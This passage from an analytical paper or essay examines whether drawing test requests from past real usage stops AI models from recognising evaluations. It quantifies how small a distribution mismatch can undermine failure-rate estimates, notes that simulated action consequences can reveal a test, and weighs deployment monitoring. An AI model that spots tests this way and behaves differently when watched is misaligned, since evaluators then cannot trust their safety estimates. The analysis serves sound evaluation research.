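The usual reply is to build tests from real usage, for example by giving a new model requests that people sent to an earlier one. If test requests and real requests have the same distribution, nothing in a request can reveal which it is. The model then treats the same share of both as tests, so its failure rate is the same on both. Jones and colleagues recommend drawing tests from past usage or from a small trial release. But they used artificial requests instead, so their results do not show whether this stops a model from recognising tests, and the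 case for it rests mainly on the argument about distributions.

That argument requires a very close match. If a set contains equal numbers of test and real requests, the best possible classifier sorts a share $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$ of them correctly. An accuracy of 51%, barely better than guessing, corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.02. A failure seen once in 10,000 tests could then occur 201 times in 10,000 uses. Old requests also leave out whatever people will try only with a more capable model. If the model also takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files, the developer has to simulate the consequences, and the simulation may reveal that it is a test even when the request was real.

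Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecasts during use, by measuring the riskiest real requests so far and estimating how much longer the release can safely continue. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests because it measures real requests. If 30,000 of them produce no failure, and the monitor would have noticed every failure, the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But by then 30,000 requests have been exposed to the risk.
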